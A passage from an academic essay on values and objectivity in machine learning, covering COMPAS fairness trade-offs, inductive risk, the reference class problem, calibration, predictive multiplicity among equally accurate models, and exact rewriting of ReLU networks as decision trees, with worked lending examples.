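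Courts have a harder problem, because nobody records the outcome they care about. Judges across the United States use COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants' risk of committing another crime, but the available data show only whom the police arrested. Johnson cites the statisticians Johndrow and Lum, who treat rearrest as an imperfect substitute for reoffending, with a bias against black people.

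People who accept the target may still disagree about which errors matter. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared more than 7,000 COMPAS scores with rearrests over the next two years. It found that the program wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Researchers then proved that a model generally cannot meet three attractive conditions together: high scores that are equally reliable in both groups, equal rates of false alarms, and equal rates of missed cases.

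An example with two groups of 1,000 people shows why. The police will rearrest 500 people in the first group and 300 in the second. In each group, the model flags 60 percent of those who will be rearrested, and 60 percent of its flags are correct. It therefore flags 500 people in the first group, 200 of them wrongly, which is 40 percent of the 500 who will not be rearrested. In the second group it flags 300 people, 120 of them wrongly, which is 17 percent of the 700 who will not be rearrested. Two of the conditions hold, and the third fails by a wide margin. As long as the groups have different rates of rearrest and the model makes mistakes, the developers have to give up at least one of the conditions.

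Johnson sees the resulting dispute as another argument about inductive risk. People who want equal false alarm rates think that wrongly flagging black defendants does especially serious harm. Defenders of COMPAS reply that judges without such a tool would probably be more biased. The mathematical result applies to judges too, so going back to human decisions would not remove the conflict.

### Whether an ideal engineer could avoid values

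Johnson argues that even a "superhuman engineer" could not build a value-free model for real decisions about people. If so, a defender of the model cannot blame such choices on the particular lender or developer, since an engineer with ideal data and no commercial pressure would also have to make them. Johnson sets aside the choice of problem, the company's motives and the biases in the records, and considers only the step from data to a rule. The argument has three premises.

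The first premise is that data underdetermine the rule, meaning that any finite set of records fits many different rules. Suppose no past borrower earned more than 200,000. A rule that keeps raising the score with income beyond that point would fit the records just as well as one that starts to lower it. Johnson traces the difficulty to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who asked what justifies expecting new cases to resemble old ones. Past success cannot justify this expectation, because relying on past success assumes that the future will resemble the past.

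According to the second premise, something other than data has to fill the gap. Johnson uses Levi's phrase "canons of inference" for whatever fills it. In machine learning, these canons include the kind of model, the limits that engineers place on it, and the loss function. An engineer who prefers the simpler of two rules that fit equally well is using a canon. No canon suits every problem, so "there can be no algorithm for building algorithms".

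The third premise, that nobody can cleanly separate these canons from social values, is the controversial one. Defenders of the value-free ideal need that separation because they admit only epistemic values. Johnson draws two objections from Helen Longino. One is that people need a reason to choose one canon over another. Insisting on consistency with accepted theories helps to preserve the neglect of women if those theories have ignored them, even though consistency looks neutral. A researcher who values novelty instead may want to change that. Either choice needs a defence, and appealing to further epistemic values only raises the question of why to prefer those.

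The other objection is that an epistemic value can take on social content from the setting where people use it. American regulators approved the sleeping pill Ambien in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. The simplest assumption was that both needed the same dose, but the researchers had treated the male body as the standard case. Twenty years later, research on sleep aids and driving showed that doctors had been prescribing women nearly twice as much as they should have. Many women still had enough of the drug in their bodies the next morning to make driving dangerous.

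The first two premises are hard to dispute. The Ambien case supports the third less well than it may seem to. It shows that a preference for simplicity can hide a social assumption, but that assumption was also false. Men and women break down the drug at different rates, so a researcher who cared only about accuracy would have had enough reason to reject it.

Johnson's second argument, from inductive risk, does not need the third premise. A program that recognises human shapes with 75 percent accuracy may be good enough to switch on office lights, but not to steer a car. One could again make Jeffrey's reply and say that the judges take all the risks, since the score belongs only to the first of the five steps that the maker of COMPAS describes for managing a case. Johnson answers that risk scores influence judges' rulings. Rudner had also objected that anyone who reports a probability accepts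 the hypothesis that it is correct. Johnson leaves open whether an ideal machine could calculate probabilities without values, but points out that most programs in use go on to classify people, which Jeffrey's reply does not cover.

### Reasons about truth and other reasons

Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, a draft dated December 2025, finds the inference from underdetermination to values too quick. For Sterkenburg, the claim that an engineer's choice is value-laden is trivial if it means only that values are among the causes of every engineering project and that every project affects things people value. It is more interesting as a claim about the reasons for the choice, which can be the reasons that actually move someone or the reasons that would justify what they do. A politician who owns a nursing home may vote for higher care benefits to make money, and justify the vote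 by pointing to inequality in health care. Sterkenburg looks for both kinds of reason in the design of learning algorithms, and separates epistemic reasons, which concern truth or accuracy, from all others.

An assumption that fills the gap in the data can have an epistemic reason behind it, because it may be a belief about the subject. A chemist who believes that every crystalline substance has one characteristic form can examine a single sample of a salt and predict the form of every other sample of that salt. The chemist goes beyond the data by relying on a belief about crystals that is either true or false.

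Yann LeCun's research group did something similar in 1989 when it built a network to read handwritten digits from American envelopes. The group knew that a small pattern that helps identify a digit in one part of an image is likely to help in other parts too, and that a digit stays the same digit when it moves slightly. It built this knowledge into the network's connections, which ruled out many possible ways of reading digits before training began. It is hard to find a political value in the belief that a slightly shifted digit is still the same digit.

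Learning theory offers more general epistemic reasons. A common procedure is to choose, from a given class of models, the one that makes the fewest errors on the training data. Theorists have proved that if the class is simple enough and the sample large enough, this procedure will very probably find a model almost as accurate as the best one in the class. The proof assumes that the examples are independent draws from a single source, but nothing else about that source. The engineer still has to pick a class that suits the problem, because "no free lunch" theorems show that every learning algorithm does badly in some possible situations. But the proof gives the engineer a reason, based on accuracy, to prefer a simple class, and it holds whatever the engineer's social position.

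Sterkenburg also rejects the idea that we must rely on values wherever we lack epistemic justification. If Hume was right that nothing ultimately justifies going beyond the evidence, then social values don't justify it either.

Sterkenburg nevertheless concludes that value judgements are inevitable in practice. LeCun's group wanted few errors, but the standard training method needs a loss function that changes smoothly, and an error count changes in jumps. The group therefore minimised the squared difference between the network's outputs and the correct ones. It also had to choose the initial weights. Convenience and computing time influenced these choices, which knowledge about handwriting did not dictate. The images came from mail that passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York, so somebody had to judge that Buffalo's handwriting was representative enough. Sterkenburg also doubts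 that one can separate the design of a learning algorithm from the earlier decision about which problem to solve, where social aims clearly matter.

How far this supports Johnson depends on whether convenience belongs with ethical and social values, which Sterkenburg does not decide. Value-free objectivity excludes only moral, social and political values. Choosing the starting weights for convenience would therefore not violate it, and the algorithm that learns to read digits may come close to meeting the standard. The lender's decisions do not come close, because the lender needs a threshold. Sterkenburg leaves aside the argument from inductive risk, but notes that philosophers generally consider it the strongest one. That argument seems to be enough for loans, since the calculation with 9 and 4 requires no view about Hume or the nature of simplicity.

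### Why data do not speak for themselves

Johnson and Sterkenburg agree that data alone never produce a rule, but others have written as if they did. In *The Immortal Science of ML*, Andrews (2025) collects claims by scientists, journalists and philosophers that machine learning can find patterns without any theory, where "theory" includes any prior knowledge or conception of the subject. Andrews calls the hope behind these claims the "theory-free ideal" and considers it a counterpart of the value-free ideal, because people who hold it also hope to make science objective by removing a human contribution.

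Andrews replies that nobody can treat several events as cases of the same thing without a concept of that thing. The lender's records contain defaults only because somebody has defined a default. Theory also enters when people collect the data, design and train the model, and judge its results.

One of Andrews's examples is AlphaFold 2, a 2021 system from DeepMind that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. The developers gave it related sequences from other species, because blocks that tend to change together in evolution may touch in the folded protein. They also designed the loss functions for this task, with a penalty for shapes that break the known geometry of the chain. To judge the results, they needed structures that biologists had already worked out by experiment.

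The contrasting example comes from research on which genes are active in individual cells. Biologists often compress measurements of thousands of genes into a two-dimensional picture and look for groups of cells in it. Supporters of the method recommend it as free from human bias. In 2021, Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested it on a known shape. They could not recover the shape from the picture, which also contained groupings that did not exist in the original. A biologist who trusted the method because it involved no theory might have reported those groupings as a discovery.

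Two contrasting cases cannot show that explicit theory generally leads to better science, but Andrews's point about concepts does not depend on them. Theory is also different from value. The belief that debt makes repayment harder is theory, and people can accept it whether or not they share the lender's priorities. If the lender's staff think the rule came straight from the data, they will not look for the assumptions in it, and the false ones will remain.

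### Which values may enter

*Demarcating value demarcation in ML* calls the value-free ideal for machine learning "dead and buried" and asks which values may legitimately influence a model. Some answers name particular values, and might admit fairness and exclude racism. Others judge a value's influence by its consequences, and many engineers accept any influence that does not make the model perform worse. The paper criticises this last view because a model can perform well in tests and still be wrong for its setting. For instance, doctors in one region may trust an accurate diagnostic system too much, and doctors in another too little. The paper therefore recommends judging a model only in relation to a particular purpose and its intended users. Johnson would give such questions to ethical review boards, like those that oversee scientific research.

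Another answer, which the paper takes from Douglas, is that values may help decide how much evidence is enough but may not replace that evidence. By this test, a lender may refuse an applicant with a 15 percent chance of default because defaults are expensive, but it may not report the chance as 30 percent because it would rather not lend to that person. The lender may also use cost-sensitive training, as long as it does not tell the applicant or a regulator that the resulting 61 percent is the chance of default.

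## Whether there is one right answer for each person

If 15 of 100 past borrowers with identical records defaulted, a lender can truthfully report that 15 percent of them did. If the lender then tells the next applicant with the same record "your chance of default is 15 percent", it goes further and presents the figure as a fact about that person. Buchinger did the same when he appealed to real chances on the Austrian labour market.

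### One person, many frequencies

Suppose this applicant is a nurse in a town where a large factory has just closed. Among past borrowers with the same income and debt, 15 percent defaulted. The figure was 4 percent among nurses and 30 percent among people from the town. All three figures can be correct, and the applicant belongs to all three groups. Philosophers call each such group a reference class, and they call the question of which group's frequency to use the reference class problem. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) traces the problem to John Venn and to Hans Reichenbach, who named it.

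Reichenbach's answer, quoted in *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, was to use the narrowest class with suitable statistics. This seems sensible, since nurses from that town with the same income and debt resemble the applicant more than nurses in general do. But each added fact can shrink the class, until the applicant is its only member and there is no frequency to look up. The rule also doesn't determine which class to use when neither of two narrow classes contains the other, such as nurses with that income and people from that town with that debt.

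Very small groups cause problems even when they are not empty. Höltgen and Williamson imagine that only three borrowers among millions share a very high income and an otherwise favourable record, and that two of them happened to default. The default rate in this group is two thirds, but it would be foolish to refuse the next such applicant because of it. A learned model avoids this by also using the records of similar people. Its developers then have to decide which people count as similar through their choice of inputs and type of model.

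The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that basically every interpretation of probability faces some version of the problem, not just those that define probability as a frequency. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) adopts his distinction between whether a correct class exists and whether anyone can find out which it is. It holds that a physical theory can settle the first question even if people can't answer the second. That may work for coins, but nobody has a comparable theory of loan repayment.

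### Whether probabilities are discovered or constructed

In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) argues that every probability is the output of a prediction method, in which somebody reduces a situation to a few facts and applies a rule that turns them into a number. For example, doctors told the actress Angelina Jolie that she had an 87 percent risk of breast cancer. They presumably treated her as a woman with a particular genetic mutation and looked up how often such women develop the disease. Other doctors might have used other categories and given her a different number.

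Even casino odds depend on a choice of this kind. A gambler who gives each number on a roulette wheel the same probability assumes a fair wheel and ignores everything else about the spin. In the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon used a device in casinos to predict the results better than equal odds do. Equal odds seem objective because hardly anyone can improve on them.

Predictions about people are less stable. Höltgen and Williamson trained pairs of models to predict incomes in the four largest US states, one on census data from 2017 and the other on data from 2014 to 2017. The two models were about equally accurate on data from 2018, but for around a tenth of people, the predictions of the best-tuned models differed by at least 10 percent. Neither training period is the correct one, so it is hard to see which prediction would be a person's real chance.

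They conclude that probabilities in social settings are "constructed rather than discovered". If every applicant had a true chance of default, developers could defend a model by its low average loss, which would suggest that it had come close to those chances, whatever choices went into building it. If there are no such chances, the developers have to defend their choice of inputs, records and loss function directly.

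Each applicant either will or will not repay, so there is a fact about each one, but a prediction of 15 percent matches neither outcome. Outcomes also don't show what the chances were. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) compares a world where every day has a 50 percent chance of rain with one where God picked half of all days at random, before time began, and made rain certain on those days and impossible on the others. No one could tell from a record of the weather which world they were in. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein infer only that individual probabilities are unknowable, not that they don't exist, but a lender has no access to them in either case.

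### What calibration can show

None of this makes all predictions equally good. A model is calibrated if, of the people to whom it gives a 20 percent chance of default, about 20 percent default, and the same holds for every other figure. Written as a formula,

P(Y = 1 | s = r) = r for every r

where Y = 1 means that the person defaults and s is the predicted chance. Anybody with the lender's records can check this for past loans, whatever they think of lending or of the borrowers. Buchinger's success rates for the high and low groups were related evidence.

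Höltgen uses a broader definition, in which predictions are calibrated for a set of events if they add up to the number that happen. If a lender makes 1,000 loans and the predicted chances of default add up to 90, 90 borrowers should default. The lender can set aside enough money for 90 defaults without knowing who will default. Höltgen also proves that if predictions are calibrated within each set of cases where the same amount is at stake, the policy with the higher expected total produces the higher total. So the lender's cost rule from the previous section has a sound basis if the lender cares about the total over many loans.

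Calibration does not determine what one applicant's estimated chance of default should be, because very different models can all be calibrated. Suppose 10 of every 100 borrowers default. A model that gives everyone a 10 percent chance of default is perfectly calibrated. If half the borrowers are tenants, who default 5 percent of the time, and half are homeowners, who default 15 percent of the time, a model that gives each group its own rate is also perfectly calibrated. Dividing the same borrowers by age could produce a third calibrated model, and a young tenant might get a different estimate from each of the three.

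Hu makes a similar point about fairness. Many philosophers and lawyers hold that if a model is calibrated within each racial group, a given score means the same thing for members of every group. Hu imagines Emily, a 20-year-old white woman with a risk score of 8. Among people with that score, the predicted outcome occurs for 80 percent of white people and 80 percent of 20-year-olds, but for 67.5 percent of women and 70 percent of 20-year-old white women. The model is calibrated by race and by age but not by sex, and the definition of calibration does not determine which figure applies to Emily.

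Developers can check more groups, but they cannot make a model calibrated in every group unless it is perfect. If a model makes mistakes, they can put everyone it is wrong about into one group, and it will be badly calibrated there. Calibration therefore depends on which groups are chosen. It supports the claim that a lender's scores are objective in the manipulable sense, since people can rely on them to work out losses, but not the claim that a score matches a fact about Emily.

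### Two lenders, two answers

A refused applicant may object that another, equally good model would have approved the loan. This complaint is more practical than the question of whether real chances exist, which the applicant may not care about.

Suppose a second lender uses a network that differs from the first lender's in one number. Its second unit is

h2 = max(0, x2 − 1.8)

so debt counts extra only above 18,000, not above 10,000. The applicant with an income of 30,000 and a debt of 20,000 again has h1 = 1, but h2 is now 0.2. The score is 2·1 − 3·0.2 − 1 = 0.4, and the second lender approves the loan. The first lender's network gave −2. The logistic function turns these scores into a 60 percent and a 12 percent chance of repayment, so this is not a case where both networks were close to undecided.

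Suppose also that both networks judge the same 100 past customers and each gets 10 wrong. They can disagree about at most 20 of these customers, because whenever two yes-or-no answers differ, exactly one is wrong. Each network must be right in half of the disagreements, since otherwise one would have more errors in total. Their good overall records therefore give no reason to believe one network over the other where they differ.

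In this example, the second network takes off less for debt, so it never refuses anyone whom the first approves. If they disagree about eight past customers, four of whom defaulted, the first would have refused all eight and the second would have approved them, and each would have made four errors. But with the earlier costs of 9 for a default and 1 for refusing a good customer, approving the eight costs 36 and refusing them costs 4. So some ties between models disappear once the lender decides how bad each kind of error is, though others will remain.

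Statisticians call the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime. The Rashomon set contains every model of a given kind whose error is within a small margin of the best:

R(ε) = {h in H : L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε}

Here H is the collection of models considered, L(h) is the share of records that model h gets wrong, h* is the model with the lowest error, and ε is the margin. If the best small network errs on 9 of the 100 customers, both lenders' networks are in the set with a margin of 0.01. Finding the best model is often impractical, so *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) measures the margin from any reference model that performs well enough. Even the list of equally good models depends on someone's choice of H, ε and the error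 measure.

Predictive multiplicity occurs when models in the set give different answers for the same person. One can measure it for a whole population by the share of people who do not get the same answer from every model. For one person, one can use self-consistency, the chance that two models drawn at random agree. If a fraction q of the models approve the applicant, it is

q² + (1 − q)²

Self-consistency ranges from 0.5, when the models split evenly, to 1, when they all agree. If 70 percent of the models approve, it is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, which is close to the minimum.

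### How much good models disagree in practice

The largest of three recent studies by number of models is *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, in which Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 networks to read five kinds of medical image, including chest X-rays, blood cells and breast ultrasounds. For each combination of image type and network design, they trained 50 copies that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. In almost every case, there was no statistically significant difference between the copies' accuracies. The copies that did best on one set of images often did worse on the next, so choosing the copy that scored best was not much better than choosing at random.

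At least two of the 50 copies disagreed on 1.2 percent of blood-cell images for one network design, and on 50 percent of breast ultrasounds for another. The blood-cell networks were about 99 percent accurate, which left little room for disagreement. The ultrasound networks learned from only 546 images, and the researchers tested them on 156. With so few test images, even a large difference in accuracy can be due to chance, so some of these "equally valid" networks may really be worse than others. The hospital still would not know which ones, and a patient's diagnosis could depend on a random number.

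In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) found less disagreement between models than one might fear. They built possible replacements for RisCanvi, a program that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to help staff judge whether someone is likely to reoffend. Their models use the records of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019 to predict whether a person will return to prison for a new crime within five years. Each model adds up whole-number points for facts about the person, and progress in rehabilitation can never raise the risk score.

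The search produced 78 models that had training error within one percentage point of the best the researchers had found and similar gaps in error rates between groups. On 1,881 people released in 2019, two randomly chosen models agreed 91 percent of the time. All 78 agreed about nearly 70 percent of the people, and the disagreements were mostly about people close to the threshold.

To judge whether 91 percent is high, Singh and Castillo worked out the lowest average agreement possible for a given error rate. If r of K models are wrong about a person, r·(K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person. Disagreement is therefore greatest when about the same number of models misjudge each person. If 78 models each misjudge 35 percent of people, close to the error rate the study reports for simple models of this kind, the minimum average agreement is about 54 percent. The actual models agreed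 far more often because they tended to be wrong about the same people.

Low disagreement between the models suggests that their decisions are less arbitrary, but not that they are accurate. If two models each misclassify 35 percent of people and disagree about 9 percent, both misclassify the same 30.5 percent. The requirements on the models may also have excluded some that would have disagreed more, and earlier work on COMPAS often found substantial disagreement. Singh and Castillo add that their search does not show whether an undiscovered model in the Rashomon set would change a particular prisoner's result.

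The 78 models gave similar answers but assigned very different numbers of points to the same facts. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the term "decision-basis multiplicity" for models that reach the same decision about a person from different features. For example, two networks might both refuse an applicant, one mainly because of debt and the other mainly because of income.

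A person may also make the decision after seeing the score. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested whether this makes a difference at a selective American university. They trained two models to predict admission, one on the previous year's applications and the other on the previous two years'. The models were about equally accurate, but they put 73.2 percent of the 19,545 applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's score to show the admissions officers, who did not know which model it came from.

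Among the 14,305 applicants with two different scores, showing officers the higher one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions hardly depended on which score they saw. The data rule out an effect much larger than one percentage point. But only about 4 percent of these applicants were admitted, so an effect of one percentage point would still have meant about a quarter more admissions.

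The experiment also cannot show whether officers ignored the scores or used them without taking small differences seriously. They had essays and recommendation letters to read, and the university never used the score as a cut-off. The lender in our example does use a cut-off and sends refusals without anyone reading an essay, so any disagreement between the models leads to different decisions.

### Whether the models can be made to agree

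Roth and colleagues argue that two people who accept the same data can't just agree to disagree about individual probabilities. If their models disagree about many people, there is a large group for which one model's average prediction is clearly higher than the other's. The two people can measure how often the outcome occurred in that group. At least one of the averages must be wrong, and they correct a model whose average is wrong by shifting its predictions for the group. Each correction lowers that model's squared error by at least a fixed amount. Since the error can't fall below zero, the corrections must end, and they end only when the models agree about almost everyone.

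The two lenders could try this on the customers they disagree about. The first network gives each of them at most a 50 percent chance of repaying, and the second gives each more than 50 percent. Half of them repaid. Eight customers are far too few for a reliable test, but if the same pattern held among thousands, the lenders would probably have to correct both networks until their average predictions for this group were close to 50 percent. They would then agree that their data give the group no better than even odds, but this would not show that the applicant should get the loan.

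Roth and colleagues acknowledge this in a heading, "Agreement is Guaranteed; Not Truth", but they think the method secures objectivity to the extent that objectivity means agreement between people. They say multiplicity is so common in practice because engineers usually search for the best model of one fixed kind, such as a network of a certain design, and many models of that kind can tie. The corrected model may be of a different kind, so a lender that insists on a small network might not be able to use it.

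Höltgen and Williamson object that the mathematics treats people as repeated draws from a fixed source, so that with enough data every kind of person would appear again. Applicants with unusual records may have no counterpart in the data, and the method cannot guarantee better predictions for them. The method also starts from a fixed choice of which facts describe a person, and much of the reference class problem is how to make that choice. These are good objections to treating the agreed figure as the applicant's true chance, but not to using the method to find large groups for which a model is wrong.

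Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, tried a version of it with 25 models on each of four data sets, including one from COMPAS. It made differences of more than five percentage points between pairs of models 91 to almost 100 percent less frequent. Accuracy ranged from 0.7 percent lower to 2.6 percent higher than when they averaged the original models. But the method works only where models differ, so it doesn't correct errors they share. To address those, the researchers also compared each model's predictions with the outcomes of similar cases.

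Another of their techniques shows that models can agree more without being more faithful to the facts. It finds past cases whose recorded outcome strongly contradicts the models' average prediction, and reverses that outcome before retraining the models. This is an improvement if the record was wrong. But if a borrower repaid against all expectations, the new training data would label them a defaulter, and the models might agree more because the technique had removed correct evidence against their predictions.

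### What to do when models still disagree

Even after such corrections, good models will give different answers for some people. Averaging many models makes the result depend less on one random start, so two teams that each do this should reach the same decision more often. This brings the decision closer to procedural objectivity. But the lender still has to choose how to combine the models. Suppose seven of ten networks give the applicant a score of 0.4 and three give −2. The average is −0.32, so the lender refuses, whereas a majority vote would approve. Singh and Castillo also point out that a combination of models is harder to interpret than a single one.

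The lender could instead let the models decide only when they agree and pass the other cases to a person. Lockfisch and colleagues tested this with groups of up to ten networks, which gave a diagnosis only if they were unanimous. The diagnoses they gave became more accurate and usually more stable, but some patients received none. This seems right for hospitals, where a doctor can order another test. A lender, however, would be sending the hardest cases back to the loan officers, whose inconsistency was a reason for using a model.

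A lottery would draw one of the models at random for each applicant. If 70 percent of the models approve, the applicant has a 70 percent chance of a loan. This reflects the disagreement among the models but gives up the consistency of a fixed rule. In the tests by Haghighat and colleagues, random selection was also 1 to 4 percent less accurate than averaging. The best argument for some variety is that when many organisations use the same model, they can all refuse the same person. If every lender used the first network, the applicant would be refused everywhere. Because the models differ, the second lender approves the loan.

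The last option is to give each person the most favourable answer that any good model gives. Singh and Castillo recommend this for prisoners, on the legal principle that doubt should count in favour of the accused. Compared with a typical single model of the same kind, the policy reduced the share of people wrongly marked as likely to return to prison, among those who did not return, from 43 to 28 percent. It also raised the share of people it missed, among those who did return, from 17 to 31 percent. Overall accuracy rose from about 65 to 71 percent, but predicting "no return" for everybody would have done about as well, because 71 percent of the people released in 2019 did not return. A fairer measure, which gives equal weight to those who returned and those who did not, rose only from 70.0 to 70.6 percent.

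The case for leniency therefore rests mainly on a judgement about who should bear the risk of error when the right decision is in doubt. Roth and colleagues suggest something similar for Kasey, an imagined person about whom two corrected models still disagree. Since few people are in Kasey's position, an institution can give all of them the benefit of the doubt or have a panel of experts review their cases. A lender may reasonably object that, in our example, half of the customers whom only the second network approved later defaulted. Someone can consistently support the policy for prisoners and reject it for loans, because losing one's liberty is worse than being refused a loan.

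Leniency, averaging, abstaining and lotteries do not help a person whom every model wrongly refuses. In the medical study, network after network gave some X-rays the same wrong diagnosis, and their unanimity made those errors look reliable. Models that learn from the same records with the same inputs do not reach their answers independently, so their agreement adds little to convergent objectivity. To find out that they are all wrong about an applicant, the lender would need evidence that none of them used, such as several years of rent payments.

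## Rewriting a network as explicit branches

Premise (2) of the argument for calling a model's decision objective was that one can state the model's rule in full as quantitative criteria. In a weak sense this is true of every network, because writing out its weights and arithmetic gives the rule. For example, the lender approves a loan if 2·max(0, x1 − x2) − 3·max(0, x2 − 1) is greater than 1, where x1 is income and x2 is debt, both in tens of thousands. But an applicant would still have to do algebra to find out how much income they need. Plain conditions on income and debt would be more useful, and for a network of ReLU units they always exist, although the list can be far too long to write down.

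### The lender's four branches

The two maximums are the only difficult part of the lender's rule. For any applicant, each unit is either active and outputs the quantity after the comma, or inactive and outputs zero. Once we know which units are active, we can replace each maximum with that quantity or zero.

For the refused applicant, with an income of 30,000 and a debt of 20,000, both units are active, so the score is

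s = 2·(x1 − x2) − 3·(x2 − 1) − 1 = 2·x1 − 5·x2 + 2

The same formula applies to everyone else with both units active. Each of the two units can be active or inactive, so there are four combinations, each with its own formula. A branch is a combination together with its formula.

| Applicants | Active units | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above debt, debt above 1 | h1 and h2 | 2·x1 − 5·x2 + 2 | Approve if x1 > 2.5·x2 − 1 |
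| Income above debt, debt at most 1 | h1 | 2·x1 − 2·x2 − 1 | Approve if x1 > x2 + 0.5 |
| Income at most debt, debt above 1 | h2 | −3·x2 + 2 | Always refuse |
| Income at most debt, debt at most 1 | None | −1 | Always refuse |

A decision tree can represent the table. The top of the tree tests whether income exceeds debt, the next level tests whether debt exceeds 10,000, and each of the four leaves holds a formula. The tree gives every possible applicant exactly the same score as the network does, so it is the same rule in another form, not an approximation.

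With a debt of 20,000, the formula becomes 2·x1 − 8, so the refused applicant would have needed an income above 40,000. With their actual income of 30,000, it becomes 8 − 5·x2, so a debt below 16,000 would also have been enough.

This kind of calculation is reliable only if the changed figures stay in the same branch. Suppose somebody with an income of 12,000 and a debt of 11,000 wants to know how far they must reduce the debt. They would need to get it below 7,000, because debts of at most 10,000 belong to a branch where the formula is 1.4 − 2·x2. Using the formula for their current branch, 4.4 − 5·x2, would wrongly put the threshold at 8,800.

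### The same step in a larger network

To do this for a layer with many units, write the inputs as a list x, the weights of the layer as a table W1, and the constants as a list b1. Then write the combination of active and inactive units as a table D1 with ones and zeros on its diagonal, so that multiplying by D1 keeps the active units and sets the others to zero. If w and c are the weights and the constant in the final score, a network with one layer of units computes

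s = w·D1(W1·x + b1) + c

When both units in the lender's network are active, D1 changes nothing. The weight on income is 2·1 − 3·0 = 2, the weight on debt is 2·(−1) − 3·1 = −5, and the constant is 2·0 − 3·(−1) − 1 = 2, as before.

With a second layer of units, the score is

s = w·D2(W2·D1(W1·x + b1) + b2) + c

Once D1 and D2 are fixed, the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds fixed numbers, so it is equivalent to one weighted sum of the inputs. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020) give the formula for any number of layers in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*.

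The tree form matters when a network has several layers, because the test for a later unit then depends on which earlier units are active. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) gives a small example in which the tree needs two different tests for the second unit. The first unit is active if x1 − x2 + 1 is at least zero. If the first unit is inactive, the second is active when −4·x1 + x2 + 4 is at least zero. If the first unit is active, the second is active when −3·x2 + 8 is at least zero, so x1 no longer affects the test.

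Each test in the tree compares a weighted sum of an applicant's figures with a fixed number, so each branch covers a convex region with straight edges. If two applicants fall in the same branch, so does anyone whose figures lie on the straight line between theirs.

### How many branches there are

Each additional unit can double the number of combinations, so n ReLU units allow up to 2^n branches. Ten units allow 1,024. Aytekin (2022) notes in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* that 64 units in the first layer already allow 2^64, or about 18 billion billion.

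Many of these combinations cannot occur for any input. In a network with two inputs, each first-layer unit divides the plane of possible applicants along a straight line, and 64 lines cut a plane into at most 2,081 pieces. Sudjianto and colleagues built a network with two inputs and six units in two layers, and found that only 22 of the 64 combinations occur. But the number that occur rises quickly with more inputs and layers.

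Aytekin's best known example shows what one can learn when the tree is small. The network had a single input, x, and learned from 5,000 examples between −2.5 and 2.5 to output x². It had four units in two layers. They were "leaky" ReLUs, which multiply a negative input by 0.3 instead of replacing it with zero. Their graph still has two straight parts, so the construction works in the same way. Four units give 16 branches, but many of these contradict themselves. Once a number is below −1.16, for example, there is no need to test whether it is below 0.32. After removing such tests, Aytekin had five branches left:

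| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| Below −1.16 | −3.67·x − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00·x − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37·x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55·x + 0.09 |
| Above 1 | 3.47·x − 2.83 |

The squares of 1 and −1 are equal, but the branches give 0.64 for 1 and 0.88 for −1. As Aytekin observes, the boundaries are not symmetrical, so the network never learned that the sign of x is irrelevant. For inputs around 0.11, it outputs about −0.23, although no square is negative. The last branch has no upper limit, so for an input of 10 the network outputs about 32 instead of 100. Someone who tested the network only on a few typical numbers might have missed all three problems.

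Aytekin also trained a small network to separate points from two interlocking crescents, a standard exercise called "half-moons". Some regions of the tree contained no training data. The network would still classify a new point there, and its output would not show that no training example supported the answer. A lender would want to know whether an applicant falls into such a region, and the branches make this easy to check.

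### Branches in real credit models

Aytekin's networks had one or two inputs. Sudjianto, who worked at the bank Wells Fargo, and colleagues applied the method to a network that predicts home loan defaults from 55 inputs. The network had ten units and so 1,024 possible branches, but the training data fell into only 62 of them. They could therefore inspect each input's weight across the branches. They checked, for instance, that a higher credit score lowers the predicted risk, as the bank's experts would expect.

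Of the 62 branches, 14 contained either a single loan or loans that had all turned out the same way. A formula based on one loan is poor evidence about the next, so Sudjianto and colleagues merged neighbouring branches with similar formulas into three groups and fitted a new formula to each. On new loans, the merged model had an 83.9 percent chance of rating a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid, slightly better than the original network's 83.2 percent. But the three formulas are a new model, and they no longer describe exactly what the original network computed.

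A larger network, with 160 units, gave a much less useful list. It was trained on about 7,900 credit records published by the scoring company FICO. These records fell into 7,423 branches, almost one for each person, and 98.2 percent of the branches contained a single record or only one outcome. One can state the exact formula for any of these people, but it usually decided only that person's case. An applicant told that they met a numerical criterion would probably assume that it had decided many other cases too.

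Neighbouring formulas can be nearly identical, so the network didn't necessarily treat everybody differently in substance. When Sudjianto and colleagues merged the branches, a single formula remained, an ordinary logistic regression. Across 100 repetitions of the experiment, the merged versions had fewer than two formulas on average and predicted slightly better than the networks. The lender in this case would do better to use the simple model from the start than to explain the complicated one.

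### Converting a whole network

The first programs for exact conversion could handle only very small networks. Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020), in *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, converted ReLU networks layer by layer, but the branches soon became too many to fit in an ordinary computer's memory. Their second program learns a smaller tree from the network's last layer. Its rules were the most compact but reproduced the network less faithfully. In their view, the right trade-off between compactness and faithfulness depends on what the rules are for.

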